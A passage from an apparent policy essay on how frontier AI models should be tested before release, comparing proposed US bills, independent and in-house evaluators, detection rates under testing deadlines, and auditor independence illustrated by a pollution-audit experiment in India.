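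Critics on the other side think that Anthropic has asked for too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had circulated reads as if the company put its business interests ahead of safety, and that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the draft would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. The running example is exactly at that threshold, so a developer could escape the rule by estimating the loss at $900 million. Both criticisms are about who writes the rules. They are good reasons for someone other than Anthropic to choose the threshold, but weaker reasons to let each developer decide how long to test.

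### Who does the testing

An outside evaluator doesn't lose sales while it works, so it has no reason to stop early or use weak methods. But it may test for too long, because an evaluator that is blamed for missing a dangerous capability and loses nothing from delays or needless restrictions never has a reason to stop.

A deadline solves that problem, but the testers may not finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for compulsory tests by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by the deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staffing. With three months to work and a detection rate of 1, a clean result would lower p to 0.55%. If understaffing cut the rate to 0.2, p would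 still be 5.7%, and the developer could release a model that ought to be restricted. The Institute suggests that, with only about five leading labs to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. The two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, rely on independent verification organizations, according to Hashim and colleagues. The outline in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and leaves states free to pass stronger laws. Evaluators inside a company could see how it elicits capabilities and try methods that need access to the weights, both of which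 should raise the detection rate, but they could also grow close to the people they are checking. None of the three bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire their own auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had told the Senate that audits must be compulsory and independent, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

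An experiment in India supports the demand for independence. Factories in Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. A failed elicitation is harder to recheck than a chimney reading, which an inspector can check by measuring again. The nearest equivalent would be for the central fund's administrators to plant capabilities in reference models and pay auditors partly according to how many they find.
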